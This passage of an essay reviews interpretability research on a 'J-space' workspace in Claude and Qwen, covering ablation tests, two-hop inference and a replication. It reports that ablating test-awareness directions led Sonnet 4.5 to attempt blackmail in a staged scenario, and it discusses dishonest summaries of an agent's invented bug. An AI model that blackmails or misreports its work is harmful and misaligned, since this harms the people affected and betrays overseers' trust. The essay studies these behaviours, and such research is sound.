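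The form of the answer may explain this better than the kind of thinking the test requires. In MMLU the model only has to recognise the right answer in the prompt, while in TriviaQA it has to produce the answer from memory. In the other four tests with little or no loss, the model also answers with a label, a choice or words from the prompt.

The exception for the ten most likely next words may add to this difference. A single-letter answer is among those words, so the ablation leaves its direction in place. A sonnet or a long name depends on words that come several tokens later, which are often not among the ten. The J-lens is designed to pick up such future words, so the ablation would remove them. The exception may also help explain why written arithmetic held up better. It protects "42" when Claude is about to write it, but not when Claude has to hold 42 silently on the way to another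 number.

The loss on TriviaQA also makes the two-hop result harder to interpret. Suppose the ablation cut success on single facts to 30%. If the two lookups failed independently, the model would answer only 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of two-hop questions correctly, even if its ability to combine facts were unharmed. Measuring the compositionality gap would help separate failures of recall from failures of combination. Researchers could test the ablated model on each fact separately, then score only the two-hop questions for which it answered both correctly. A near-zero score on those questions would be much better evidence that combining facts requires the J-space.

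The two-hop result is also evidence about memorised shortcuts. The swap failed to produce the matching answer for 30% of the same 50 prompts in the same model. If Claude kept the old answer in those cases because it had memorised a direct route to it, that route should have survived the ablation too, and accuracy should have stayed well above zero. So either shortcuts explain few of the failed swaps, which would count against the shortcut view, or the heavy ablation also destroys shortcuts, which would mean that it isn't specific to inference through a bridge entity.

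#### When "automatic" is defined by the result

The Anthropic researchers use "automatic" for the tasks that a language model can still do without the J-space. Many of these tasks resemble things that people do without deliberate focus, but the researchers accept that the match is partial. They suggest that "automatic" could be defined, for a language model, as not depending on the J-space. The claim that automatic tasks don't need the J-space would then be true by definition.

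The claim that flexible inference needs the J-space is testable only if someone decides which tasks are flexible before seeing the results. The researchers chose the language and line-width tasks because the distinction seemed clear there, and they say they can't yet predict which other computations will use the J-space. They suggest that a model needs the J-space when the context determines which part of the network must receive an intermediate result. To test this criterion, people could use it to sort a new set of tasks before anyone runs the ablation.

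A task the model can still do after the ablation may still depend on a shared code that the ablation didn't reach. A typical vector has about 25 active J-lens directions, so removing the ten strongest leaves many in place, and the J-lens misses concepts that have no word of their own. The ablation also can't distinguish one shared workspace from a dozen smaller hubs for countries, people, numbers and so on, because it removes the strongest directions at each position and would therefore disable every hub whose code lined up with words.

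#### A better control

The same researchers tested necessity more convincingly in an experiment on honesty. They took 10,000 partly completed tasks and added a question to each, such as whether there were principles the model should be thinking about. They trained Haiku 4.5 only on its answers to these questions, then tested it without the added questions. In one test, the model had to summarise the progress of an agent that had invented a software bug. Training lowered the average dishonesty score from 0.25 to 0.07.

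Training had also increased the presence of words such as "honest" and "ethical" in the J-space. When the researchers removed the directions for 176 such words, the trained model's dishonesty score rose to 0.22, while the original model's stayed at 0.25. This comparison is better than one with random directions because general damage should have affected both models. In a second test, which used role-plays with hidden deceptive instructions, the effect was less specific to the trained model. Removing the directions raised its score from 0.05 to 0.23, but also raised the original model's from 0.38 to 0.48.

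This is the closest the work comes to testing newly taught material. The model learned something in one context and used it in another, and in the first test most of the benefit depended on the J-space. But it had learned to recall familiar principles, and did not have to learn a new fact and combine it with another.

Ablations are also harder to interpret when the model writes at length, because what it writes affects everything it writes afterwards. In another experiment, the researchers removed directions for words such as "fake" and "fictional" while Sonnet 4.5 faced a staged opportunity for blackmail. The share of answers that explicitly called the situation a test fell from 71% to 3%, and attempts at blackmail rose from none to 13 out of 180. Neel Nanda, who leads language-model interpretability at Google DeepMind, objects in *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* (2026) that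 the ablation may simply stop the model from writing such words. The change in behaviour may then come partly from the altered text and not from the silent code. Nanda still expects some real effect, because the unablated model never attempted blackmail, even when it didn't mention a test. The same problem could affect the honesty experiment, though its answers were short summaries. Two-hop questions with one-word answers largely avoid it.

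### Capacity and broadcast

Researchers can also test necessity without removing anything. If flexible inference needs a workspace with limited capacity, filling it with other content should make inference harder. Dehaene and Naccache proposed tests of this kind because people show such interference when they try to do two demanding tasks at once.

Dehaene and Naccache at first thought the J-space might be too large to be comparable to human working memory. It holds about 25 active words at a time, whereas most estimates of working memory are three or four items. But many of those words can describe one idea. When the Anthropic researchers gave Claude lists of unrelated words, only about six of the words it had read were in the J-space at any comma, and only one or two at any single layer. When the words were all from one category, such as animals, nearly the whole list of 80 appeared after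 Claude had read the first few, including animals it hadn't read yet. The animals soon disappeared once the list switched to colours. Dehaene and Naccache conclude that the J-space may hold something more like one state of mind than dozens of separate items.

In the interference test, Claude could hold two concepts at once but had trouble with multi-step arithmetic while holding an unrelated concept. This moderately supports the idea that multi-step inference needs space that other contents can occupy. But a second instruction might make any task harder, so the evidence would be stronger if the same instruction didn't impair a routine task. Answering the question about Russ's spouse requires only one bridge entity, so limited capacity shouldn't be an obstacle unless the prompt includes another task.

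Another proposal adapts an experiment on conditioning, in which people need conscious access to link two events separated by a delay. Claude saw sequences in which the first word determined the last (for example, "river" always ended a sequence that began with "violin"), with a varying number of unrelated words in between. In preliminary results, removing the J-space impaired Claude's predictions when the gap was long, but not when the two words were adjacent. This suggests that linking distant words can depend on the J-space even when the rule is simple. So distance might explain part of what the researchers attribute to flexibility.

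Dehaene and Naccache see the wide connections of J-lens directions as a close parallel to broadcast in the brain. They also note that the J-space is spread over ordinary units that carry other information too, whereas their theory predicts dedicated neurons with long connections. The best evidence on whether broadcast is necessary comes from the attention heads that copy J-lens directions between positions. The Anthropic researchers inserted a concept while Claude read a prompt, then asked what it had detected. Switching off the best 1% of these heads lowered the rate of correct reports from 54% to 9%, while switching off random heads from the same layers did not lower it.

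Butlin and his co-authors find the evidence about these heads inconclusive. The researchers selected the heads by their average scores, so each head might carry only part of the J-space or copy it imperfectly. A transformer also has no clearly separate modules, which makes it hard to say what would count as broadcasting to all of them.

### A replication on an open model

All of these removal tests used Claude, whose weights are not public, but Anthropic released code for the J-lens and the prompts for its main experiments, so others can try the method on open models. Nanda, with Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia, tested it on Qwen 3.6 27B, a 64-layer model. They calculated the lens from only 25 passages of 128 tokens each, while Anthropic used 1,000 passages. The smaller sample probably made little difference, since Anthropic found that ten passages worked almost as well as 1,000.

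| Experiment | Result on Qwen 3.6 27B |
|---|---|
| Changing what the model reports | Weak but positive |
| Telling the model to hold a concept in mind | Moderate success |
| Separate bands of layers | Similar, but less clear |
| Working across languages | Replicated for both reading and swapping |
| Recognising a misspelt word | Replicated |
| Finding an implied association | Low scores, which Nanda still counts as a success |
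| Two-hop questions | Swapping the answer always worked better than swapping the bridge entity |
| Planning a rhyme | Failed |
| Arithmetic with several steps | Failed |

Nanda considers the core claim replicated. It holds that models keep intermediate results in a kind of working memory, and that the J-lens gives partial access to it. But the tests closest to silent combination were the least successful. He suspects that the failures in rhyme and arithmetic came from errors in the replication or from Qwen's weaker abilities.

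For the two-hop result, he suggests that the questions were too easy and that the items in them were related in a simple way. Suppose that the code for a capital is the code for its country plus a fixed direction *c* that means "capital city". Then

$$\text{Beijing} - \text{Paris} = (\text{China} + c) - (\text{France} + c) = \text{China} - \text{France}$$

Replacing France with China would then be the same change as replacing Paris with Beijing, so swapping the bridge entity could produce the right capital without the model looking it up. Nanda thinks this is unlikely in Claude, because in its middle layers swapping the bridge entity worked considerably better than swapping the answer. Swapping the bridge entity has no such advantage in Qwen, so the swaps don't yet show that Qwen does a second lookup.

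Nanda's review independently supports the existence of a working memory, but not the claim that flexible inference fails without it, because the experiments it lists as replicated don't include splitting the code, the language and line-width tests, or removing the J-space. Nanda's account also allows for inference without a shared code. He argues that two circuits may use a private direction instead of a shared one if one reads "basketball" only when the other has produced it.

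One of the team's new findings shows that whether a representation seems necessary can depend on how it is disrupted. In Qwen, the J-lens often showed Chinese tokens meaning "what does this mean" after ambiguous sentences such as "A boiled egg every morning is hard to beat", which Qwen normally recognised as a pun. When the team pushed the model's vectors away from those tokens, Qwen was more likely to miss the pun and, in one example, praised eggs as a healthy breakfast. Only removing the directions had little effect. Removal is the fairer test of whether the model needed those tokens, because pushing a vector in the opposite direction puts the model into a state it may never enter on its own. However, removal may have missed part of the code, since Nanda expects J-lens directions to match the model's own concepts imperfectly.

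The forum post *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* tests whether the J-lens improves on the logit lens in the early layers of GPT-2, a much older and smaller model. That comparison has little bearing on whether inference depends on what the lens finds.

### Facts whose history is unknown

The two-hop prompts in all of these tests use natural facts, which Claude may have seen together in training. Claude may have learned to depend on a code for "spider" from text that mentioned webs, spiders and eight legs together. The ablation could therefore show that Claude needs the J-space to answer such questions without showing whether it needs the J-space to combine facts it has never seen together.

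A brief search found no study that applied the J-lens to separately taught synthetic facts. Such a study is feasible because Balesni and colleagues trained open models on these facts, and the lens takes little compute. Their models could combine one invented fact with one familiar fact, so that case would be a good place to start. If a model learns that an invented person's favourite programming language is Scala and can then name its creator, "Scala" should appear in the J-space before the answer does. Removing it should reduce the two-hop score to chance, while the model should still recall each fact when asked directly. If the score did not fall, the model must be combining the facts in some other way, perhaps through private pathways or the learned geometry of its codes.

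The failure with two invented facts would need a different test, because the model already fails without any intervention. Researchers would first need to check whether a code for Hay enters the J-space when the model reads "Russ's spouse". If it doesn't, they could insert the code that forms when the model reads the name "Hay" and see whether the answer changes to Showing. Single-token names would work best for the invented people, since the J-lens can't yet reliably read longer ones.
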